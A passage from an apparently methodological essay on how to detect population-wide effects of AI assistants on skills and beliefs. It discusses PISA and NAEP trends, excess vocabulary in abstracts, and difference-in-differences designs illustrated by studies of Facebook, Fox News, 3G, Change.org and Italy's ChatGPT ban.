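Such a reversal could mean that assistants did more harm to better-off students, who may have started using them sooner. It could equally mean that the pandemic had set poorer students back further and that they then regained some ground relative to everyone else. PISA's data on who uses AI can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because students who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. The PISA averages are compatible with assistants having caused a moderate loss in reading or having had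 no effect. In mathematics, they don't rule out a small benefit.

### Other baselines

PISA is not the only series that began before late 2022.

| Series | Last baseline | Rounds since | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA, 15-year-olds | 2022 | 2025 | Tests in 2029 |
| NAEP, American pupils in grades 4 and 8 | Early 2022 | Early 2024, early 2026 | The 2026 results, due in early 2027 |
| OECD Survey of Adult Skills, ages 16 to 65 | 2022 to 2023 | None | A new round, probably no earlier than 2029 |
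| General Social Survey, American adults | 2022 | 2024, 2026 | The 2026 data, probably in 2027 |

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of American pupils, already allows a small interrupted time series. Average reading scores in fourth and eighth grade fell by 3 points between 2019 and 2022, or 1 point a year, and continued to fall at the same rate between 2022 and 2024, losing 2 more points. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 2 points after 2022, having fallen during the pandemic. But pupils took the 2024 tests only about 15 months after ChatGPT's release, when most of them had probably used it little or not at all, so the 2026 results will be much more informative.

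NAEP also has a separate long-term series, which tested 13-year-olds between October and December 2022. Those scores are a very well-timed baseline, but they will only be useful for comparison if someone repeats the test.

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills is the best baseline for adults, because interviewers visit people at home and supervise the literacy, numeracy and problem-solving tests. Its second round reached about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies. Fieldwork ran from 2022 into 2023, so some respondents took the tests after ChatGPT's release, but too soon afterwards for using it to have changed their skills much. Most countries have only one earlier measurement, from 2011 to 2012, so researchers can calculate the change between rounds but can't check whether it was steady. Average literacy improved in only two countries, Finland and Denmark, over that period and stagnated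 or fell in the rest. Researchers who make a simple before-and-after comparison in 2029 could therefore easily mistake a decline that began before AI assistants for a new one.

Researchers could also use the adult survey to follow birth cohorts. The OECD has compared 15-year-olds from PISA 2009 with adults of the same birth years in both rounds of the adult survey, after converting the scores to one scale. In most countries with data, literacy had risen by early adulthood, and in some, including England and Norway, it kept rising until about age 30. The 15-year-olds of PISA 2022 will be about 22 in 2029. If their literacy improves less between those ages than the 2009 cohort's did, something has probably interfered with how young adults build on what they learned at school. The cause might not be AI, and differences between the two tests could distort the comparison.

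For beliefs, the longest American series is the General Social Survey, which has asked many of the same questions since the 1970s and includes a ten-word vocabulary test. Its interviewers worked mostly in person until the pandemic, and the survey then moved partly online. This makes earlier and later results harder to compare, because people often answer sensitive questions differently without an interviewer in the room, and someone at a computer can look up the words. The European Social Survey, which is also moving away from face-to-face interviews, planned to run the old and new methods side by side in its 2025 to 2026 round. That is the right way to change a survey, because the overlap shows how much of any change in the answers comes from the method.

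### Excess vocabulary in scientific abstracts

The clearest interrupted time series so far tracks word use. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Its method comes from studies of excess deaths, which compare the number of people who died in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

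For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it every year and projected the share for 2024 from the change between 2021 and 2022:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

The formula leaves out data from 2023 because assistants might already have affected that year's abstracts, and it predicts no further decline for words that were becoming less common. If a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, the formula predicts 1.3% in 2024. If the word actually appeared in 5.3%, the excess is 4 percentage points.

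"Delves" appeared about 28 times as often as expected. More common words such as "potential" and "crucial" increased by a smaller factor, but in far more abstracts. Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one of a set of such words and subtracted the number expected. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on at least 40% in some groups of papers. These are lower bounds because an author can use an assistant without any of these words ending up in the abstract.

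This series avoids most of the problems with PISA. The same calculation, run for every year back to 2013 as in the check with pretend dates described above, shows no comparable change in style in any earlier year. The series also covers a different shock, the pandemic, when the excess words were mostly nouns for new subject matter, such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown", whereas those of 2024 were mainly verbs and adjectives that suit any subject. It is hard to think of anything other than language models that would make biologists and surgeons start using "delve" in the same year.

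The study detected a change in how scientists write, which might be harmful, helpful (many of them write in a second language) or neither. It doesn't show that anyone's own vocabulary changed, since the words may have come straight from the assistant. Recordings of speech are better evidence of that. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use more of the words that ChatGPT uses especially often, including "delve" and "meticulous".

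Some of those speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore studied 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words that chatbots overuse became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. This comparison strengthens the evidence, because a change in topics should have affected both sets of words. The most likely explanation is that people had picked up the words from text they read or heard. If so, people who never use an assistant may be picking them up too, which would be a spillover effect.

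The claim to a lower bound also becomes weaker once authors have learned to write "delve" unaided, because counting the word then overstates how many of them used an assistant. Publicity about the word has the opposite effect. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in academic abstracts soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024. If a word's frequency appears to return to its old trend, the reason may be only that writers have learned to delete it.

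### Endoscopists before and after an AI aid

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among endoscopists who used an AI tool that marks possible polyps on live video of the bowel. The tool is not a chat assistant, but the study is relevant because it is one of the few to measure what people can do without AI, in real work, before and after AI arrived.

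Four Polish centres introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, doctors used it or not depending on the date of the examination, so some patients still had an ordinary colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for differences between the patients, such as age and sex.

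Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, wrote in an accompanying commentary that the study was the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, counting those with the aid. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas whether or not AI had affected their skill.

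Another result in the study gives some support to this objection. After the change, doctors who used the aid found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it three months earlier. Trials have generally found that such aids raise detection. Either the doctors' skill fell so much in three months that even the aid couldn't make up for it, or something else was lowering detection in all examinations. Such a rapid loss of skill would be surprising, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but doctors could become less watchful without losing skill once they were used to having a prompt.

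The study also doesn't establish a trend. It compares three months before the change with three months after, which assumes that the detection rate would otherwise have stayed the same. Monthly rates for the previous two or three years, which hospitals often already have, would have shown whether a drop of 6 percentage points was unusual and whether rates tended to fall in winter or when the clinics were busy. The result is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it provides only a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect.

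### Changed tests and changed samples

A trend can also change because the measurement changed. PISA tests one subject in the most detail each round, and according to OECD's *What is PISA?* that subject was reading in 2018, mathematics in 2022 and science in 2025. The fall in reading since 2018 therefore starts from a much more detailed reading test than those used in 2022 and 2025.

Students may also approach the same questions differently. Besides the drop in reported effort, more of them gave fast, wrong answers in 2025. PISA randomly assigns students to take reading in the first or second hour, so the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* could check whether they were running out of stamina. If they were, scores should have fallen most among students who took reading second, but in most countries the fall was, if anything, larger among those who took it first. Giving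 the same answer to every item in a list of contradictory statements is a common sign of inattention, but the average share of students who did so across 23 OECD countries was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

Changing the date of a test can change the average score. According to the UK government, England's pupils took PISA between February and May 2025, when about a third of them were in year 10 and the rest in year 11. Wales and Northern Ireland tested in September and October. The OECD lists England among the places whose testing dates changed during the decade, and estimates that pupils there gain about 24 points a year in reading. If a change of date left a third of pupils a school year less advanced than before, it could lower the average by up to 8 points without any effect from AI. That is more than the 5-point threshold for harm in the earlier example about English pupils.

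The mix of students tested can also change between years. In Catalonia, schools excluded 5.6% of students from PISA in 2022 and 23.2% in 2025. The OECD thinks exclusions on that scale probably push scores up, and it does not report Catalonia's results separately. In poorer countries, the usual problem is that the sample expands to include weaker students. As more 15-year-olds stay in school, the test includes students who would once have dropped out, and the average can fall even if nobody is learning less.

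The OECD deals with this by tracking the score reached by the best-performing quarter of all 15-year-olds, including those who are out of school. Nearly all of that quarter would have been in school anyway, so rising enrolment hardly affects them. In Paraguay, average reading scores have been falling by 23 points a decade, but the score reached by the top quarter has held steady. Researchers can use the same method wherever the makeup of a sample has changed and they know the size of the whole population.

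### Gradual effects and missing baselines

People began using assistants at different times, and any effect on skill or belief may take years to build up. Gradual effects like this are the hardest for an interrupted time series to detect. Suppose that assistants have been lowering average reading scores in OECD countries by 1 point a year since the end of 2022. By the spring of 2025, the loss would have been between 2 and 3 points, but a line fitted to the three earlier rounds would have a margin of error of about 5 points. By 2029, the loss would be more than 6 points, but the projection would extend seven years past the last baseline and its margin would have grown to about 7. A steady loss amounting to a third of a school year could therefore go undetected for two rounds in a row, and so could a benefit of the same size.

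More frequent measurements help researchers estimate the earlier trend and see whether it changes as AI use grows. But they may not reveal an effect so slow that it looks like the old trend continuing. Reading, for example, was already falling before 2022. A researcher who fits a downward curve to the pandemic years will project a steep decline, and may mistake a real effect of AI for part of it. If the researcher fits a straight line instead, they may attribute to AI a curve that was already there. As with thresholds, researchers should at least choose the line before the new results come out.

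Many outcomes have no baseline. PISA tested computational problem solving for the first time in 2025 and found that 64% of students across the OECD were proficient. No comparable figure exists for 2022, so nobody can say whether assistants had raised or lowered that share. Existing series can also develop gaps. Chalkbeat reports that more than 40% of the American students who took PISA in 2025 never received or completed the background questionnaire, partly because of a month-long pause in federal work on the survey. As a result, there are no American figures for how scores changed among richer and poorer students, the comparison that shows the sharpest break elsewhere.

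Researchers can sometimes build a baseline after the fact from material created for other reasons. They have done this with PubMed abstracts and podcast recordings, and might also use old exam scripts, court filings, patient records, letters to newspapers and software revision histories. These archives are good evidence about language and the quality of work because they preserve what people produced. They contain much less about what people could do unaided, how long they would persist with a problem, or whom they turned to for advice. Measurements that start now will provide a baseline only for later changes.

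## How the timing of a rollout can reveal an effect

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing when a second population lived through the same events without gaining access. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that did not gain access from the change over the same period in a group that did. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, traces the method to John Snow's 1855 study of a London cholera outbreak.

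### Two groups and two periods

Suppose a company gives an assistant to half of its offices. It tests the programmers in every office just before the rollout and again a year later, measuring the share of planted bugs they find without AI.

| | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that gained access | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Offices that did not | 58% | 57% | −1 |
| Difference between them | +2 | −4 | −6 |

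estimated effect = (after − before, with access) − (after − before, without access) = (53 − 60) − (57 − 58) = −6 points

A researcher who looked only at the offices with access would attribute a 7-point loss to the assistant, including 1 point that programmers lost everywhere, perhaps because the second test was harder. A researcher who compared only the final scores would estimate a loss of 4 points, because the offices with access had started 2 points ahead. Difference-in-differences removes both errors as long as scores in the two sets of offices would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, an assumption called parallel trends. The two sets don't have to start with the same scores.

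When whole offices gain access, the estimate also includes the effects that colleagues in the same office have on each other, so it comes closer to the overall effect than a comparison of users with non-users does. It still misses spillovers between offices. If the programmers without access lost their 1 point because they spent the year reviewing AI-written code from the other offices, the assistant caused the first group to lose 7 points, but the subtraction gives an estimate of only 6.

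### Why the standard regression misleads

Organisations often extend access in stages, which gives researchers a staggered rollout with several groups and several dates. Of 93 difference-in-differences papers that Goodman-Bacon counted in five journals in 2014 and 2015, half had this structure. The usual approach was to fit one equation to all the data:

score of a group in a period = the group's usual level + a level shared by all groups in that period + β × access + noise

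Access is 0 before a group gets the assistant and 1 afterwards, and researchers interpret β as the assistant's effect. Goodman-Bacon proved that β is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data. Larger groups and groups that gain access near the middle of the study get more weight. Some of these comparisons use a group that already has access as the control. This is a problem because the effect on that group may still be growing, even though its access no longer changes.

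In the smallest possible example, an early group gains access in period 1 and a late group in period 2. Each group loses another point for every period it has access, and nothing else changes.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Late group | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Between periods 0 and 1, the early group loses 1 point and the late group loses nothing, so the comparison gives −1, which is right. Between periods 1 and 2, the late group gains access and loses 1 point, but the early group loses another point too. The comparison therefore gives −1 − (−1) = 0, although the true effect on the late group is −1.

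The regression gives these two comparisons equal weight, so its estimate is −0.5. The true average over the three cases in which a group had access is (−1 − 2 − 1) ÷ 3 = −1.33, so the estimate is less than 40% of the true average. The regression would understate a growing benefit in the same way.

A longer gap between the two dates makes the faulty comparison worse. If the late group had not gotten access until period 3, the regression would compare each group's score in period 3 with its average over periods 1 and 2. By that measure, the late group would have lost 1 point and the early group 1.5, so access would appear to have helped the late group by half a point.

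None of this matters if the effect arrives at once and then stays the same. But in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) point out that assuming a constant effect is often implausible, because it means the effect can't change with the length of exposure or from one calendar period to another. Both kinds of change are likely with assistants. Skills may fade gradually, and an office that gains access in 2026 starts with a far more capable assistant than an office that gained access in 2023 did.

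The error can be large in real data. Goodman-Bacon reanalysed a study of American states that introduced unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The standard regression estimate was about 3 suicides prevented per million women, while the average effect after the reform was closer to 5.

### Comparing only with groups that still lack access

The repair is to stop using groups that already have access as a comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group in each period. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

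effect on group g in period t = (change in group g from just before it gained access until t) − (change over the same time in groups without access at t)

Researchers then average these effects to suit their question. Averaging by length of access shows whether harm builds up, averaging by group shows whether early and late groups react differently, and averaging by date shows whether newer assistants have different effects. In the three-period example, the method estimates an effect of −1 for the early group in period 1. It can't estimate an effect for either group in period 2, because everyone has access by then.

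The comparison group can consist of never-treated groups, which don't gain access during the study, or not-yet-treated groups, which haven't gained it yet. Never-treated groups are better for studying slow effects because they remain available throughout. But they may be unusual. A firm that still bans assistants when all its competitors use them may handle secrets or be badly run, and its staff may be changing differently from staff at other firms.

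Not-yet-treated groups are often more similar to the groups that went first than never-treated groups are, and including them makes the comparison group larger and the estimate more precise. But fewer of them remain as the rollout proceeds, and they may change their behavior in anticipation. For example, programmers who know that an assistant is coming in the spring might put off learning a new language. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which examines open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times, uses not-yet-treated projects as its comparison group. Those projects chose when to adopt, so the parallel trends assumption is harder to defend than if someone else had set the dates.

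### When the comparison group runs out

Once the last group gains access, researchers cannot estimate effects after that date without further assumptions. Callaway and Sant'Anna note that if every group eventually gains access, the last one has no valid comparison group. Researchers can track the effect on the first group only for about as long as the gap between the first and last access dates.

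This seriously limits studies of slow harm. Suppose that a company equips its first office 18 months before its last, and that unaided skill in each office then falls by 1 point a year for a decade. The study can detect a loss of at most 1.5 points. Once the last office is equipped, the gap stays at 1.5 points while both offices keep declining, and a researcher who watches only the gap might conclude that the damage has stopped. If the loss eventually levels off in both offices, the gap will close, which would look like a recovery even though neither office has regained any skill.

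Researchers can also estimate the effect of longer access if they assume that access affects every group in the same way. In the three-period example, the early group is 1 point behind the late group in period 2. If the late group lost 1 point in its first period of access, as the early group did, then the early group has lost 2 points in total. That is correct in this example, but the method relies on the assistant and the way people use it staying the same between the two rollout dates. Each further step in the calculation also adds sampling error. Keeping one group without access for longer is safer, if the organisation will agree to it.

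### Facebook's spread across American colleges

The model case is a study of Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. Between those dates, the company added colleges in stages, and students could join only with an email address from a college that had access. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) collected the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges, taking most of the dates from archived copies of its front page. They matched the dates to more than 430,000 responses to the National College Health Assessment, a student survey whose questions stayed the same from 2000 to 2008.

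To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's organisers revealed only the semester when Facebook arrived at each one. The colleges therefore fell into four groups, one for each semester from spring 2004 to autumn 2005. The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so Braghieri and colleagues counted students as exposed if their college had it. That suits a study of population-wide harm, because the result includes the effect on students who never joined but whose friends did. About 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005.

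The main outcome was an index of poor mental health that covered symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and diagnoses and treatment for depression. After Facebook arrived, the index worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that this was about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to about 27%. They also calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This last figure is much less reliable, partly because it assumes that harm does not accumulate with use, while their results suggest that it does.

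The study also illustrates the problem with the standard regression. With four groups and no colleges that never got Facebook, the regression averages 12 comparisons, and in half of them, the comparison group is colleges that already had Facebook. When Braghieri and colleagues traced the effect semester by semester, the standard regression showed a fairly constant effect after Facebook arrived. Four newer methods, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, showed the harm growing. The 0.085 estimate comes from the standard regression, so if trends were parallel, it is more likely to be too small than too large.

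The newer methods could follow the effect for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived, because by autumn 2005 the last group of colleges had it too. To study longer exposure, Braghieri and colleagues compared students at the same college in the same survey. In early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had had access to Facebook for one full semester, and a final-year student for more than three. Mental health was worse among students with longer exposure. This comparison assumes that the usual difference between older and younger students would have stayed the same without Facebook, but it doesn't require different colleges to follow parallel trends. It misses any harm that falls equally on everyone at a college.

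### How convincing is the Facebook result?

The company did not choose the order of colleges at random. In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles (2023) objects that the study relies heavily on comparing students at colleges like Harvard and Duke with students at community colleges. The first group had worse mental health even before Facebook, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD (standard error 0.040) and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance when the last group is dropped.

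Braghieri and colleagues say that leaving out any one group does not significantly change their result. That is true, but the estimate of 0.059 is uncertain enough to be compatible with both 0.085 and zero. They replied to Eckles that the first group had the longest exposure and perhaps the most vulnerable students, so omitting it could make the average effect look too small. Eckles answered that if those students were more vulnerable to begin with, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same path as everyone else's.

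The study's estimate falls only slightly, from 0.085 to 0.077, when each group of colleges is allowed its own straight-line trend. This is a better defence of the study than the one offered by the newsletter ParentData, which called the evidence for harm convincing partly because it saw limited differences between early and late colleges before Facebook arrived. That argument is hard to reconcile with the study's own description of the first group's starting point as starkly different. Braghieri and colleagues also checked whether Facebook had merely made students more willing to admit to problems. They found no change in how many students left the mental health questions blank, or in reports of other stigmatised experiences such as sexual assault.

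On balance, the study is good evidence that early Facebook did some harm to students' mental health, and weaker evidence about how much. Like any such comparison, it can't detect harm that began on every campus at the same time.

### Why similar earlier trends are not enough

Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the groups' outcomes moved together before the rollout. In the Facebook study, the differences between groups showed no visible trend in the semesters before Facebook arrived. This check helps because groups that were already diverging would probably have kept diverging. But the assumption is about what would have happened after the rollout without access, which nobody can observe.

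The check can also miss a drift that matters. Suppose the offices first in line for an assistant were already losing half a point a year relative to the others, or 1 point over two years of earlier data. If the standard error of that difference is also 1 point, a conventional significance test will miss the drift about 83% of the time. Over the two years after the rollout, the same drift will produce another 1-point loss, which would be wrongly attributed to the assistant.

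Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, warn that such tests may have too little statistical power, and that relying on them creates further problems. One is that some studies pass because chance hid a real drift. Eckles makes a similar point about the Facebook study, where the estimates for earlier semesters are close to zero but have wide confidence intervals.

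Whether trends are parallel can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose that 20% of students at one college and 10% at another are depressed, and that a recession raises both rates by half, to 30% and 15%. The trends are parallel in proportional terms, but the rate has risen by 10 percentage points at the first college and only 5 at the second. If only the first college got Facebook that year, difference-in-differences in percentage points would show 5 points of harm that Facebook did not cause. A large difference in starting levels is therefore a warning sign, even though the method subtracts it.

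Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can compare groups with similar characteristics, which can help but doesn't guarantee parallel trends. In a 2018 draft, they applied the method to minimum wages in American states and found that increases tended to reduce teenage employment, whereas a standard regression showed no such effect. But when they tested for parallel trends, they found evidence against them, even after adjusting for differences between the states, and they advised readers to treat the result with care.

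### How large a violation can a result survive?

Researchers can't prove that trends were parallel, but they can ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) does this by using the differences in trend before the rollout to set a limit on the differences that might have arisen after it.

In one version, the researcher finds the largest change in the gap between the groups from one period to the next before the rollout. The researcher then assumes that, without access, the gap would have changed by no more than M times that amount in any later period. Setting M to 0 means exactly parallel trends, setting it to 1 allows violations as large as the worst one before the rollout, and setting it to 2 allows violations twice that large.

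Suppose the gap between two sets of offices never changed by more than 0.4 points a year before the rollout. Afterwards, the estimated loss from access grows by 1 point a year, with a margin of error of 0.8 points.

| Years of access | Estimated effect | 95% interval if trends are parallel | Interval if M = 1 | Largest M that still shows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.8 to −0.2 | −2.2 to +0.2 | 0.5 |
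| 2 | −2 | −2.8 to −1.2 | −3.6 to −0.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −3.8 to −2.2 | −5.0 to −1.0 | 1.8 |

The interval widens by 0.4 points on each side every year, because violations can add up. After one year, the result is statistically significant, but it would not hold if there were a violation as large as the worst one before the rollout. After three years, it would hold even with a violation almost twice as large as that one. The largest M at which a conclusion still holds is called its breakdown value. For simplicity, the table treats the 0.4 as exact, whereas the full method also allows for error in measuring it.

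Longer follow-up helps here only because the effect keeps growing. A one-off loss of 2 points would have a breakdown value of 3 after one year but only 1 after three, because the possible violation grows while the effect stays the same. The table also assumes that some offices still lack access in the third year.

Another version suits groups that were already drifting apart steadily. It extends the earlier drift past the rollout and limits how much its slope can change from one period to the next. If the early offices had been losing 0.3 points a year relative to the others, the method would project that loss forward and allow the rate to change by up to a chosen amount each period. This is more sensible than assuming that the drift stopped on the day the assistant arrived.

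Both versions still require judgement. The worst violation may be so large that almost no result holds up if the earlier data include the pandemic, while the limit on violations may be too strict if the data cover only a few uneventful years. A post on the World Bank blog Development Impact explains that more earlier data help because a difference in trends has had more chances to appear, and the resulting bounds can be narrower. Eckles suggested that this kind of analysis would have been useful in the Facebook study, where the earlier estimates were imprecise.

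### ChatGPT arrived almost everywhere at once

Facebook's rollout suited these methods unusually well because students could not join until their college had access, most joined soon afterwards, and they had few close substitutes. OpenAI, by contrast, released ChatGPT across much of the world at the same time in late 2022, so most countries had no group still waiting for access. In those countries, the release date alone allows little more than a before-and-after comparison, as with PISA. Countries that gained or lost access at other times are the exceptions.

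Staggered rollouts still happen inside organisations, when a university buys licences for one faculty at a time or a firm equips one office after another. But they rarely take people from no use to heavy use. Suppose 60% of a firm's staff already use ChatGPT on their own, and an official licence raises the share to 90%. Only 30% of the staff start using an assistant because of the rollout. If using one lowers a person's score by 4 points, and there are no spillovers, the office average will fall by 1.2 points relative to offices without a licence.

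Dividing the 1.2 points by 0.3 recovers the effect of 4 points, provided that the licence makes no difference to people who were using an assistant anyway. The division also magnifies the uncertainty, so a margin of error of 2 points becomes nearly 7. The result applies only to people who started using an assistant because of the licence, and they may react differently from those who had been using ChatGPT since 2022. It leaves out any spillovers that had reached both sets of offices before the study began.

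## Regions and countries that gained or lost access at different times

ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, but a few countries lost access for a while and some never officially had it. Some AI tools also reached one country before another. Researchers can apply difference-in-differences to these cases, with whole populations as the groups. They have already used this approach to study whether television and mobile internet changed what people believed.

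### Fox News and mobile internet

The conservative Fox News Channel began broadcasting in October 1996. By November 2000, it was available in about 20% of American towns with cable. The channel had to persuade each local cable company to carry it, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns with and without the channel. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available.

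The towns that got Fox News early were, on average, more than twice as large as the others. After DellaVigna and Kaplan adjusted for geography and features of the local cable system, the two sets of towns were similar in population and voting history. They also checked elections from before the channel existed and found that towns with Fox News in 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans, relative to other towns, between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. But an earlier draft of the study had found no effect, so an estimate this small depends on the data and adjustments behind it.

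*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web browsing and video. It combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In an average region, 3G reached another 39% of the population over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

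Regions that get a new network early may be changing in other ways too, so Guriev and colleagues also used differences in lightning frequency to estimate the effect of 3G. Lightning causes power surges that make networks more expensive to run, so regions with frequent strikes tended to get 3G more slowly. In this analysis, too, 3G reduced confidence in government. The older 2G networks, which carried text messages but very little of the web, did not have the same effect.

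The loss of confidence may not have been harmful. It occurred only where governments did not censor the internet, and in the least corrupt countries confidence rose. Real corruption scandals also changed people's perceptions more in regions with 3G, so some people had evidently learned something true about their governments. A researcher who finds that assistants have lowered trust in an institution would likewise need to know whether the institution deserved that trust.

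### Change.org's ten-week head start

The petition website Change.org offers a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. It launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in late 2023 and in Australia ten weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia.

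| | Typical level | Estimated effect of access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +55 words | +49 to +62 |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades | +1.2 to +1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.583 | +0.055 | +0.051 to +0.059 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 27% | −1.11 points | −4.12 to +1.90 |
| Share reaching 10 signatures | 28% | −4.65 points | −7.74 to −1.55 |

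Petitions became longer, more complex and more alike, but no more successful. Poor writing doesn't explain this, because people who rated a sample of petitions thought those written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, by about 0.9 SD. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked local knowledge, that readers may have suspected AI use, or that people may have put less effort into promoting petitions they had done little to write. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the tool is unlikely to have simply attracted weaker writers. The number of people starting petitions did not change, and people who wrote one petition before the launch and another after it showed the same pattern.

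The comparison suits a population-wide question because it measures how alike the petitions are and includes every petition written with access to the tool, though people used the tool for only a little over half of them. The estimates show the effect of a website adding its own AI tool, rather than the effect of AI in general, because Australians could already paste in a draft from ChatGPT.

The results for style are more secure than the result for signatures. Few events could lengthen the median petition by half within weeks in three countries but not in a fourth. The fall of 4.65 points in the share of petitions reaching 10 signatures is easier to explain in other ways, because the main comparison relies on one country, Australia. For example, Australia's national referendum in October 2023 might have made people there more willing to sign petitions. Corpus and colleagues also had to exclude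 the 27 weeks when Change.org was testing the tool on some users, so their comparison assumes that trends stayed parallel across a gap of half a year. Adding New Zealand and India to the comparison gave similar results, which makes a purely Australian explanation less likely.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI cut off Italian users on 31 March 2023, after Italy's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data, and restored access on 28 April. Two research teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store software and work on it together. They compared Italians with programmers in nearby countries and reached conflicting conclusions.

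The first results appeared while the ban was still in force. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian output had fallen by about 50% for two working days. This figure covered only software releases (finished versions for others to download) by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these programmers made a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, nor did releases by programmers without an affiliation.

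Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced those results in a new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more programmers and more kinds of work over four working days. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer issues (entries that record bugs and other tasks). Among people who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing something on a given day rose about 2 percentage points, from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing less experienced programmers down.

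Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers for 16 weeks and found that output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15% among the newest quarter of users.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
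| Period of the ban behind the main result | 2 working days | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Overall result | Releases down by about half | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
| Less experienced programmers | Not the main focus | Output up | Output down 15% |

Bonabi and colleagues criticise the earlier work for covering only a few days, but that doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Their own weekly estimates show an 8% fall in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The two teams used different comparison countries, measures of output and cutoffs for counting a programmer as experienced. Because reasonable choices like these can reverse a result, neither finding is strong evidence of how ChatGPT affected beginners.

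#### Knowledge sharing and new skills

Bonabi and colleagues also counted how often people reviewed each other's code, reported problems and joined discussions. This knowledge sharing did not change detectably during the ban, but in the four weeks after access returned it was 9.6% above its pre-ban level. They attribute the rise to ChatGPT freeing up time for helping others. But if access had been raising knowledge sharing before the ban, losing it should have caused a fall. The rise was also statistically significant in only one of the four weeks, so it may have had another cause.

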